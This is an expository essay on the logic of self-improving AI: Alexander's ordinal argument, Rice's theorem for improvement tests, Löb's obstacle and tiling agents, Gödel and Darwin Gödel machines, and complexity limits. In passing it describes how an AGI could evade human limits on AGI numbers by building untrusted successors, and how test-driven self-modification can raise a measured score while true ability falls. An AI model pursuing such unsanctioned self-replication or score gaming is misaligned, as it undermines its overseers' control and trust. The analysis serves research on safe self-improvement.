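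The model gives a research field one reason to tolerate lasting disagreement. The team of two covers both classes because its members make incompatible assumptions and neither abandons them. If the group adopted a fixed rule for settling on one theory, it would become a single learner and have the same limits as one. On this argument, keeping rival schools going is worthwhile if their mistakes do little harm, or if something outside the group is likely to show which school is right.

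## Can an agent build one that knows more than it does?

Communities can add members by building them, so the intelligence they can reach depends on how agents compare with the agents they build. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann noticed two convincing but contradictory answers to the question of whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself. Machine tools suggest that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes, because it has to contain a full description of the product as well as the means of assembling it. But very simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants, which suggests the opposite.

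### A machine that builds machines

Von Neumann designed a machine that can build any machine whose description it receives. *From Idea to Reality* describes its three units: a building unit that reads a tape and assembles the machine described there, a copying unit that duplicates the tape, and a control unit that coordinates the two. If the tape describes the whole three-unit machine, the machine builds a copy of itself and gives it a copy of the tape.

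Von Neumann's design uses the tape twice. The building unit follows it as instructions, and the copying unit duplicates it without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on forever. Copying passes any change in the tape to all later generations, and some changes produce offspring that can do more than their parents. Von Neumann thought that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build simpler machines, but that machines above that minimum can build ones more complex than themselves.

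Programs can reproduce in the same way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives both self-printing programs and von Neumann's machine from Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, which also underlies the self-describing functions. The theorem is that for any computable way of turning one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version.

### Children that prove more theorems

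A machine with more parts need not know any more. The logician John Myhill compared parents and children by the theorems they can prove, in a 1964 essay, *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction*, that Burks (1970), in *Essays on Cellular Automata*, reprinted. Myhill showed that a machine can have an endless line of descendants, each of which proves more than its parent. A simple version of the construction works like this:

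1. A machine carries a list of axioms, T, and prints the theorems that follow from them.
2. Between theorems, it builds a child with a copy of its own program and a copy of the list.
3. It adds one axiom to the child's list, the statement that T is consistent, or Con(T) for short.

An agent that proves theorems in a theory T can build a child that proves everything its parent can, and also proves Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. The parent cannot prove Con(T) if T is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The child then builds its own child in the same way.

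A child can be inconsistent even if its parent's axioms are consistent. Suppose the first machine has the usual axioms of arithmetic plus the false axiom that those axioms are inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, this list is consistent if the usual axioms are. The child inherits the list and adds an axiom stating that the list is consistent, which implies that the usual axioms are consistent too. This contradicts the false axiom it inherited, so the child "proves" every statement, true or false. This can't happen if the first machine's axioms are all true, because true axioms are consistent and so each new axiom is true as well.

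Other statements could take the place of Con(T). *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a machine, M, that searches through T's theorems and stops if it finds a proof that M never stops. If M did stop, T could prove that M stops, by following M's steps, and would also have proved that M never stops. So if T is consistent, M runs forever and T cannot prove it. A child with the extra axiom "M never stops" would know something its parent does not. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson constructed a machine with 7,918 states that never stops, although the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove this.

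### Continuing past the finite

Even Myhill's endless line of machines leaves some truths unproved. One program can list the axioms of every machine in the line, so their axioms together form a single theory, which cannot prove its own consistency either. Adding an axiom that says this theory is consistent gives the starting point for a new line.

Ordinals number the stages of such a process. They start with 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω·3, ω<sup>2</sup> and ω<sup>ω</sup>. Counting up through the ordinals can go on forever, but every countdown ends after finitely many steps. From ω, the first step down must go to some finite number, such as a million, which leaves at most a million steps. From ω·2, the first step might go to ω + 1,000, which leaves at most a thousand steps to ω and then a finite countdown.

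In 1939, Alan Turing studied chains of theories along the ordinals and showed that for every program that never halts, some chain proves that it never halts by stage ω + 1. The result does not get around the halting problem, because it depends on how the chain describes its own axioms. Suppose a program q never halts. Someone can write a second program that lists the axioms of stages 0, 1, 2 and so on while running q, and that adds a contradiction to the list if q halts. Since q never halts, the list contains exactly the right axioms. The next stage adds the statement that the list is consistent, which implies that q never halts. Turing's own construction is more elaborate, but trusting his chain also requires already knowing that q never halts.

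Solomon Feferman strengthened the result in 1962. At each stage he added a statement stronger than consistency, roughly that if the theory proves a formula for each whole number separately, the formula holds for all whole numbers. He showed that these chains can reach every true statement of arithmetic. But no program can pick out the right chains, since such a program could list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's first theorem rules out. A closed community of programs therefore has no general way to choose which chain to follow.

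### Scoring an agent by its ordinals

In the opposite direction, Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proved that under certain conditions a child must know less than its parent. Samuel Alexander, who works at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, looked for a simple structure that captures what it means for machines to build machines that build machines. His scale uses programs that print other programs:

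- The program "End" stops at once and prints nothing. It stands for 0.
- The program "Print('End')" prints the first program and stops. It stands for 1.
- The program "Print('Print('End')')" prints the second and stops. It stands for 2.
- A program with a loop prints "End", then "Print('End')", then the next, and so on forever. It stands for ω.
- A program that prints only the looping program stands for ω + 1.

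In general, a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals its outputs stand for. "End" qualifies because it prints nothing. Alexander takes the smallest set of programs that fits this definition, which excludes circular cases such as a program that prints its own text. Running a notation, then one of its outputs, then one of that program's outputs, and so on, eventually leads to "End", but with the self-printing program this process would go on forever.

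An agent's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every notation it knows to be a notation. An agent would score ω·2 if it recognized the looping program and every program that wraps it in finitely many print commands, but nothing higher. Alexander idealizes knowledge by assuming that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows and that it knows nothing false. He imagines putting the agent in an empty room, cutting off its senses and telling it to spend eternity listing all the relevant facts it knows.

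No program can list all the notations and nothing else. If one did, it would print only notations, so it would be a notation itself. It would then have to print itself, and so stand for an ordinal greater than its own, which is impossible. Every truthful agent that is a program therefore has a score, and some notations stand for ordinals greater than that score.

### Why a trusted child scores lower

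Suppose a truthful parent, X, builds a truthful child, Y, and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, gives an informal proof that X must score higher than Y:

1. X writes a program, P, that simulates Y in the empty room and prints every program that Y would list as a notation. To write P, X only has to paste Y's code into a simulator.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is a notation.
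3. X therefore knows that P is itself a notation.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the notations Y knows, which is exactly Y's score.
5. X's score is greater than the ordinal of any notation X knows, including P, so it is greater than Y's score.

X never has to run P, so the proof still holds if simulating Y would take far too much computation. It also holds if X modifies itself, since the modified version counts as the child. Choosing the child at random doesn't help. If X knows only that Y is one of ten candidates, and still knows that Y is truthful, then it must know that all ten are truthful, so each scores lower than X.

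If Y built a child on the same terms, that child would score lower still. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so every such line of descendants must end, though no single limit on the number of generations applies to every line. Alexander argues that the endless descending chains of theories logicians have constructed do not contradict this, because those constructions work only in languages weaker than those an AGI would understand.

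The theorem still allows a parent to build better and better children. In the earlier paper, Alexander imagines a master agent that forever designs more intelligent agents, each less intelligent than the master itself. If the master scored ω<sup>2</sup>, for example, its children could score ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on.

A child may also learn from the world after its creation. If a reliable teacher tells it that some large program is a notation, and its parent did not know this, the child may overtake its parent. Alexander answers that at any moment the child has made only finitely many observations, so someone could give the parent the same list and put it ahead again. This compares the two with equal information, but a real parent may never receive the list. The question doesn't arise in a closed community, because it has no such teacher.

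### Why Myhill's machines escape

The two results do not conflict, because Myhill's parent does not know that its child is truthful. The child's axioms include Con(T), so if the parent knew they were all true, it would know that T is consistent. But the parent knows only what follows from T, and Con(T) does not follow from T. The parent is programmed to add the new axiom and has no grounds for it.

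The theorem also limits self-copying. An agent that knows its own code can print a copy, but it cannot also know that the copy is truthful. If it did, the theorem would imply that it scores higher than the copy, which is impossible because their scores are equal. William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985 that an idealized agent of this kind cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

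If the programmer who sets up Myhill's line knows that the first axioms are true, she can prove that every later axiom is true. She also knows the code of every descendant, so by Alexander's theorem she scores higher than each of them.

The descendants may not even rise on Alexander's scale. Georg Kreisel showed that adding a true statement of arithmetic to a theory of the usual kind never raises the ordinal that proof theorists use to measure its strength. Alexander notes that his score resembles such measures. Each consistency statement is a statement of arithmetic, so Myhill's machines could go on learning new theorems forever while all having the same score.

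### Two parents who keep secrets

The proof requires one agent to know the child's whole code. Alexander points out that two parents could each write part of the code and hide it from the other. He argues that if the parents trust each other, they should both be able to trust the child, although neither could write the program P. In that case, the theorem no longer implies that the child must score lower than either parent.

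Alexander compares this with the Knight-Darwin law, inspired by Charles Darwin and the horticulturist Andrew Knight. It holds that no line of organisms can continue forever if each has only one parent. Under his assumptions, an endless line of agents in which each knows that its children are truthful would also need some children with more than one parent.

Trust between the parents is not quite enough. Both might write honest code that fails when someone joins the parts together, for example because one part numbers a list of facts from 0 and the other from 1. A simple design avoids this. Both parents approve the child's rules of reasoning, and each privately adds one fact that it knows. The following case shows how such a child could surpass them both:

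- The first parent knows the code of some other agent, Z, but not whether Z is truthful. It adds the code.
- The second parent knows that Z is truthful but has never seen its code. It adds that fact.
- The child knows both, so by the same proof as before it scores higher than Z.
- Each parent lacks half of what the proof needs, so both may score lower than Z.

The child gains by combining what its parents know separately. The secrecy adds nothing to the child's knowledge and only keeps the parents from making the same gain. If the first parent had told the second Z's code, the second would have passed Z without building anything.

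| Builder | Does it know the child's code? | Does it know that the child is truthful? | How the child compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine in Myhill's line | Yes | No | Proves more theorems |
| An agent that copies itself | Yes | No | Has the same score |
| A lone parent that trusts its child | Yes | Yes | Has a lower score |
| Each of two secretive parents | Only its own part | Yes | May have a higher score |

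Alexander adds the caveat that if a single agent built both parents, and could infer their child's code and truthfulness from the parents' own, the child must score lower than that agent. He leaves open how the first AGIs that humans build might limit the intelligence of all later ones.

The same reasoning extends to parents without a common ancestor. Imagine an agent, C, that knows everything any member of a finite community knows and everything that follows from it. C is truthful if all the members are, since valid deductions from truths yield only truths. A program can also list C's knowledge by merging the members' lists and drawing conclusions. If two secretive parents in the community each know half of their child's code, C knows all of it. C also knows that the child is truthful, because the parents know this. By Alexander's theorem, C scores higher than the child.

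C also gains nothing if the child joins the community. C could already run the child's code to find any statement the child would make, and accept it because it knows the child is truthful. So if a closed community builds only agents whose code and truthfulness its members jointly know, its combined knowledge never grows, whatever its members hide from each other.

A community's intelligence may shrink if each generation disappears after building the next. The old members' combined knowledge includes the code of every new member and the fact that each is truthful, so it scores higher than the new members' combined knowledge. An endless series of such generations is therefore impossible, even if every child has many parents. The community can avoid the decline by keeping its old members, or by copying them without knowing that the copies are truthful.

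C is imaginary, however, and no actual member has to know what C knows. A child of secretive parents can know more than anyone else in the community, and its ability to combine scattered knowledge may be very valuable.

### How much this rules out

In his earlier paper, Alexander presents the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines that design still better ones. He concludes only that such an explosion is not inevitable, and even this depends on whether real builders resemble the parent agents in his theorem and whether his score has much to do with intelligence.

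Alexander does not claim that his score is the one true measure of intelligence. He accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions and that an agent could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals. He suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. He defends the score by arguing that naming much larger ordinals takes creativity, pattern recognition and an ability to generalize. He compares the notations to a ladder on which every agent has some rung it can't reach.

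The proof itself weakens this case, because the parent gets ahead of the child by wrapping everything the child knows in one more program, which takes no creativity. Kreisel's result also means that the score leaves out most of what mathematicians care about. Goldbach's conjecture is a statement of arithmetic, so learning that it is true would not normally raise an agent's score.

Even if the score has nothing to do with intelligence, there still cannot be an endless line of agents in which each knows the next one's code and knows that the next one is truthful. Alexander proves this using ordinals, but the result does not mention them, and the agents hardly need to know what an ordinal is. They need only one axiom about the set of notations, that a program belongs to the set if all its outputs do.

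It is less clear that builders know what the theorem assumes they know. Alexander argues that a designer presumably knows its product's code, and would want a highly intelligent product not to believe mathematical falsehoods. He cites Gödel's remark that a creator must know all the properties of its creatures, because they have only the properties it gave them. That is too strong for programs, since a programmer may know every line of a program and still not know whether it halts.

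People who train neural networks have the code in the sense that the proof requires. The program and its numerical settings are a finite text that they can copy into a simulator, even if they don't understand how the network works. But the theorem doesn't apply to them, because they don't know that everything the network would ever assert about mathematics is true, and for many networks it plainly isn't. A person who breeds programs and keeps the ones that pass a test is in the same position, since passing finitely many tests doesn't prove that every later answer will be true.

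This also undermines Alexander's tentative suggestion that people worried about AGI getting out of control could limit how many different AGIs they build, perhaps to just one, because a single AGI would be restricted in what it could produce. The restriction applies only if the AGI builds only children it knows to be truthful. An AGI willing to take a risk could build children the way Myhill's machines do, or by training and testing them.

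A builder can make the theorem apply by attaching a proof checker to the network. The combined system asserts a statement only if the network finds a proof from fixed axioms and the checker confirms every step. If the builder knows the axioms are true and the checker is correct, it also knows the system is truthful, so the builder must score higher than the system. Everything the system asserts follows from axioms the builder already accepted.

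In that case, the builder "knows" the system's theorems only in Alexander's idealized sense, which includes every consequence of its beliefs, even those it could not derive in a billion years. The network might find a proof in an afternoon that its builder would never have found. Alexander accepts that a child may be so much faster and better at solving problems than its parent that the parent could never have the resources to simulate it. He compares the line of descendants to the hydra in a mathematical game, which seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies in the end. For a community that wants proofs, cures or spacecraft, a faster child may be far more useful than one with a higher ordinal.

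## Can a community know that it has made an improvement?

A community that trains, breeds or rewrites its successors must decide which to keep. It may discard a better agent or replace a good agent with a worse one. No test that always gives an answer can avoid both mistakes for every possible successor. How much this matters depends on which successors the community considers, and on whether it needs a reliable test at all.

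### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that extends the undecidability of the halting problem to many other properties of programs. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. "Prints 1 when given 0" and "never prints a false theorem" are two such properties.

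Suppose a test could decide, for every program, whether it prints 1 when given 0, and a programmer wanted to know whether program P halts on input x. She could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then prints 1. The new program prints 1 exactly if P halts on x, so the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The general proof replaces "prints 1" with any behaviour that has the property being tested, provided that a program that never halts on any input lacks that property. If a program that never halts has the property, the same proof works for the opposite property.

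Rice's theorem also applies to "better than our current agent", if "better" depends only on behaviour and some but not all programs are better. Particular cases may still be easy. For example, a programmer can show that a new sorting routine is better by proving that it always sorts correctly and giving one list that the old routine gets wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover a change that gives the same answers faster, because it doesn't deal with speed.

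### A test for improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a community that proposes changes and tests each one. In its model, every agent is a program with a true score, which may be uncomputable. The test is a program that takes the current agent and a candidate, and always halts and either accepts or rejects the candidate. It is sound if it accepts only candidates with a higher true score than the current agent, and complete if it accepts all such candidates. A test can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

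No always-halting test for improvement is both sound and complete. The proof gives an agent a score of 1 if it prints 1 when given 0 and then halts, and a score of 0 otherwise. Suppose the current agent prints 0, so its score is 0. For any always-halting test V, Kleene's recursion theorem provides a candidate that runs V on the current agent and the candidate's own code, then prints 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. V is wrong in both cases, because the candidate is an improvement exactly when V rejects it.

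The same proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) also conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that improvement is undecidable in general.

Moser and colleagues then consider an easier task. A searcher receives the current agent and the code of a program that lists proposals, and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. They prove that no always-halting searcher can do this for every list. They say that Rice's theorem doesn't address this task, but their result follows from it in a short step. To test a single candidate, someone could give the searcher a list that contains the candidate followed only by copies of the current agent. A correct searcher would return the candidate if and only if it was an improvement, so it would be a sound and complete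 test, which Rice's theorem rules out.

Several variations on the test make no difference:

- **Coin tosses.** As with other yes-or-no tasks, an ordinary program can replace a test that tosses coins and errs with probability at most one third.
- **Memory.** A test that remembers earlier candidates may misjudge different ones as its memory changes, but in every state it misjudges some.
- **Several agents.** Since one program can do the work of a whole community, the theorem also applies to tests of changes to a group of proposers, reviewers and a coordinator.

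Moser and colleagues exempt tests that consult a human, because they do not regard such a test as a program that always halts. This exemption depends on whether human judgement is computable, which is disputed. If it is, a panel that must vote by a deadline also counts as a program that always halts.

They acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem and that their methods are classical. They claim three things as new: the model, the explicit candidate that the test gets wrong, and the result about searchers. The candidate is a concrete example of the failure, but the result about searchers adds little because it follows so directly from Rice's theorem. Their results about tests with time limits go further beyond Rice's theorem.

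### What a time limit restores

Real tests have time limits. Suppose the score counts an answer only if it arrives within T steps, and the community considers at most B proposals, each of which must arrive within a fixed time. A program can then simulate every candidate for T steps and return the first one that scores higher than the current agent. The program always halts, returns only candidates that raise the time-limited score, and returns one whenever the proposals that arrive in time include such a candidate.

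The candidate from the impossibility proof causes no problem here. It would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it would run out of time and score 0. The limits can be large and can vary, as long as a program can calculate them before the search begins.

The guarantee covers only the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents in which every replacement raises the limited score and lowers the true one. With six tasks, it looks like this:

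| Agent | Correct within the limit | Correct but too late | Wrong | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First successor | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second successor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third successor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each successor solves one more task quickly but can no longer solve one that its predecessor solved slowly. A perfect test of the limited score accepts all three successors, although the last agent solves only half the tasks that the first could. No candidate refers to the test or to itself, so this problem differs from the one in the impossibility proof.

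Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss in this example. But no fixed limit would expose every such loss, because the same kind of example can be constructed with a longer delay.

Time limits also matter for claims about general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. It concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, even if the agent runs the procedure on itself, and that self-improvement schemes that depend on such certification are ill-posed. This impossibility doesn't apply if there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit and outcomes whose probabilities are known fractions, because a program could then check for AGI by simulating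 every possible outcome.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A test can examine what a candidate successor does on chosen tasks, but a community that hands over control also has to approve decisions the successor hasn't made yet, and it may want to do so by proof. In 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced work on this problem by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

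The main obstacle is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. For any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can prove S itself.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Make a new theory, U, by adding the axiom "S is false" to T.
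2. U proves that S is false, so it also proves that T doesn't prove S.
3. T fails to prove S exactly when adding "S is false" causes no contradiction, which means exactly when U is consistent. U can prove this equivalence, so U proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U must be inconsistent. Adding "S is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves S.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It can't foresee the successor's actions, so it would like to reason that the successor will act only on proofs, and that whatever T proves safe is safe. To use this argument, it must prove in T, for every action b, that "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe. So if T is useful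 for telling safe actions from dangerous ones, the agent cannot approve its successor in this way.

The agent acts on its own proofs, but it can't approve an exact copy of itself on the grounds that the copy's proofs will be correct. It could check each proof before letting the copy act on it, but then it would have to take part in every decision.

An agent can vouch for a theory weaker than its own. Let T<sub>1</sub> be a theory T<sub>0</sub> plus the principle that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true. Let T<sub>2</sub> add the same principle about T<sub>1</sub>, and T<sub>3</sub> about T<sub>2</sub>. An agent that uses T<sub>3</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>2</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>1</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>0</sub>. The last agent can't approve a successor that uses T<sub>0</sub> or anything stronger, so the line stops after three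 approvals.

Starting from a stronger theory can delay the end of the chain of approvals but can't prevent it. A theory that contains all of T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on can be used to justify trust in any of them. Each approval still moves to a smaller ordinal, as with Alexander's trusted children, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

This matters little to a community that replaces its agents once a year, since T<sub>0</sub> could already be strong enough for ordinary mathematics and the community could start a million levels above it. It matters more to an agent that rewrites itself thousands of times a second, which would use up a million levels within minutes. A limit of this kind applies only when approving a successor depends on everything it proves being true. A community can continue the line of successors if it tests them or proves something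 narrower about them.

### Probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem concerns what a theory proves outright, so an agent that is only very confident in its successor's reasoning may avoid the obstacle. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed a version of this idea called probabilistic reflection. They showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and be right about its own probabilities to any desired precision. If the probability it gives a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that it does.

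The remaining imprecision prevents a contradiction, much as random answers do for reflective oracles. Let G be the statement "the probability of G is less than one half". The only consistent probability for G is exactly one half, and at that value the system doesn't have to determine which side of one half the probability is on. However, no program can compute these probabilities, because such a program could be used to separate the provable statements of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which is impossible.

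Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day, like market prices. No trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. It follows that the system learns to trust its future beliefs and becomes confident that its axioms will not produce a contradiction within any computable length of proof.

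These guarantees hold only in the long run. Nobody can say in general how many days must pass before the system's confidence in a particular successor is reliable, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Neither method gives a firm guarantee to a community that wants to approve a successor today.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, but note that he didn't prove that such agents would preserve their properties. They sketch basic results about this preservation for agents that maximize expected utility, including agents that use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy and does not revise it after later observations.

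### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and the reward it is supposed to maximize. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher, but it must first prove that switching now will bring a higher expected reward than continuing to search for other rewrites.

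Because the proof compares switching now with searching further, the machine doesn't accept a small gain if it can prove that waiting would be better. But the proof relies on axioms, and if they misdescribe the environment, a rewrite that is provably better may be worse in practice.

The machine also misses real improvements. Moser and colleagues show that any test that accepts a change only with a proof in a fixed, sound system misses infinitely many improvements, even with unlimited time. Under their simple scoring rule, an agent that runs forever gets 0, so replacing it with a program that prints 1 is an improvement. A system that could prove every such improvement could confirm, for every program that never prints 1, that it never does, and no sound system can do this.

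Löb's theorem restricts the machine further. If a rewrite keeps the proof searcher and axioms, the machine can't justify the rewrite by proving that all its later proofs will be right. But it may be able to show that the new code will do everything the old code would have done, only sooner. That argument doesn't require the proofs to be right, since the old code would have relied on the same ones.

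### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of self-rewriting code but doesn't require proof that each change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proof is impossible in practice for most changes. For example, an extra tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

Their machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. At each step, the machine picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few children. The agent reads the logs of its tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The machine tests each new agent on ten tasks at first, then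 tests the promising ones on more.

Over 80 steps, which took about two weeks, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Progress was slower when the agent that wrote the changes stayed the same, or when the machine kept only its latest working version. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule requiring an improvement at every step would have ended that line of descent.

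The gains also held with a different language model and on a different benchmark. When the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original's score. These results are good evidence of better coding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume better coding also means better self-improvement, though the weaker results with an unchanging writer support this assumption.

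In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it no longer considered SWE-bench Verified a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. The original and evolved agents used the same language model, so memorized solutions alone don't explain the gain, but the scores are hard to interpret.

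Several later systems change how the search works or what it can alter. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also includes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can edit its procedure for generating changes. In the original version, an agent could rewrite its own code, but the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed.

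The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the combined success rate of an agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) states that an oracle for the true rate would be enough to implement a Gödel machine if the standard of evaluation stayed fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine only estimates this rate from a limited number of tests, so it lacks the Gödel machine's guarantee.

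Iacob and colleagues also let the evaluators improve. Their system divides the search into periods and uses one fixed evaluator in each. At the end of a period, the system replaces the evaluator only if a new one scores higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. After a replacement, it deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, since scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

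If each estimate of an evaluator's accuracy is within some margin of the truth, a replacement can be less accurate than its predecessor by at most twice that margin. This bound applies only to accuracy on the fixed examples and to one replacement at a time, so accuracy could still fall slightly with every replacement.

On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of long programming tasks, the system's coding agent solved 82.1 per cent of tasks that the search had not used, against 75 per cent for the agent from a search with fixed evaluators. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. In a simple standard agent, the same model solved 68.8 per cent at low effort and 83 per cent at high effort, so the search gained about as much as raising the reasoning effort did. Scores this high also leave little room to measure further progress on DeepSWE. On Polyglot, the difference between the two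 searches was smaller, 71.7 per cent against 69.9.

The results are harder to judge where no objective test exists. The system's best proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from a panel of three graders, while a human-designed agent averaged 4.07. However, one of the graders came from the system. Without that grader, the system's agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed agent 4.08. The human-designed agent also earned full marks more often, on 55 per cent of its proofs compared with 48.3 per cent for the system's agent.

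### Improvement without certification

A process can produce improvements without being able to certify them. Evolution produced human minds with no procedure for checking whether a new variant is more intelligent or will do well in future conditions. Moser and colleagues likewise point out that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement.

Unreliable steps can add up to reliable progress. Suppose each change a community accepts has a 60 per cent chance of raising its ability by one unit and a 40 per cent chance of lowering it by one. After 1,000 changes, the expected gain is 200 units, with a standard deviation of about 31. An overall loss is therefore extremely unlikely, even though the community might be unable to tell whether any particular change helped.

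This depends on the mistakes being independent and roughly as large as the gains. In the six-task example, the test never counts slow answers, so every mistake goes in the same direction and more steps only make the result worse. Testing with different tasks and time limits helps because the mistakes are then less likely to all have the same cause.

Some mistakes are also irreversible. If each change carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of destroying the agent that makes it, a single line of successors has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 changes. Life survived such risks in evolution because enormous numbers of lineages existed at once, most of which died out. A community can protect itself in a similar way by keeping old versions and trying changes on separate copies. A community that relies on a single successor lacks this protection, so it has much more reason to want proof.

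## Can a closed community create new information?

Even if a community recognized all improvements, it would still have to get their content from somewhere. A closed community has only what it started with and what it can compute from that. By one standard measure of information, computing adds almost nothing, so several writers have concluded that a closed community can learn almost nothing new.

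### What a long computation adds

Since one machine can do the work of a whole community, let a single program, p, stand for a closed community with everything its members know at the start. Let x<sub>t</sub> be everything the community has stored after t steps. A short recipe reproduces x<sub>t</sub>: run p for t steps, then print what is stored. The recipe contains the text of p, the number t and some fixed instructions, and writing t takes about log<sub>2</sub> t binary digits. Kolmogorov complexity, K, measures the shortest such recipe, so

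K(x<sub>t</sub>) ≤ K(p) + log<sub>2</sub> t + a small remainder

The remainder covers the fixed instructions and a few digits that mark where t ends.

Suppose p has a complexity of a billion bits, about 125 megabytes, and the community runs at 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second for ten billion years. It takes about 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> steps, a number with 118 binary digits. Counting the marking but not the fixed instructions, the whole run adds about 130 bits to the original billion, and running for twice as long adds one more bit.

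The bound covers every agent the community builds, because "run p for t steps and print the agent just finished" describes a successor completed at step t. The community would need something like 2<sup>1,000</sup> steps to build a successor a thousand bits more complex than itself. Even the few bits it does gain are uninteresting, because they specify only when the output is read. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on reaches numbers of ever higher complexity in the same way. If the community stops by itself and marks its final product, the description doesn't need to include t, and the log<sub>2</sub> t term disappears from the bound.

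The programmer Matt Mahoney applied this reasoning to recursive self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a simulation in which agents improve themselves without outside information or an outside test to select among them. Three months later, in *A model of RSI* (2008), he announced a self-improving program that he called "rather trivial". A reader replied that rewriting is an illusion, since the changing program can always be treated as data for a program that stays fixed. In *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs* (2010), Mahoney infers that the knowledge of such a system grows only logarithmically, because the nth program in the series can be reproduced from the first program and the number n. A million rounds of self-improvement therefore add about 20 bits.

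The mathematics is sound, but using it to draw conclusions about knowledge requires assuming that an agent knows more only if its complexity is higher, and that assumption is the argument's weak point.

### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit on what a community can prove. For every consistent formal theory that can express facts about programs, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity greater than L, even though all but finitely many strings do.

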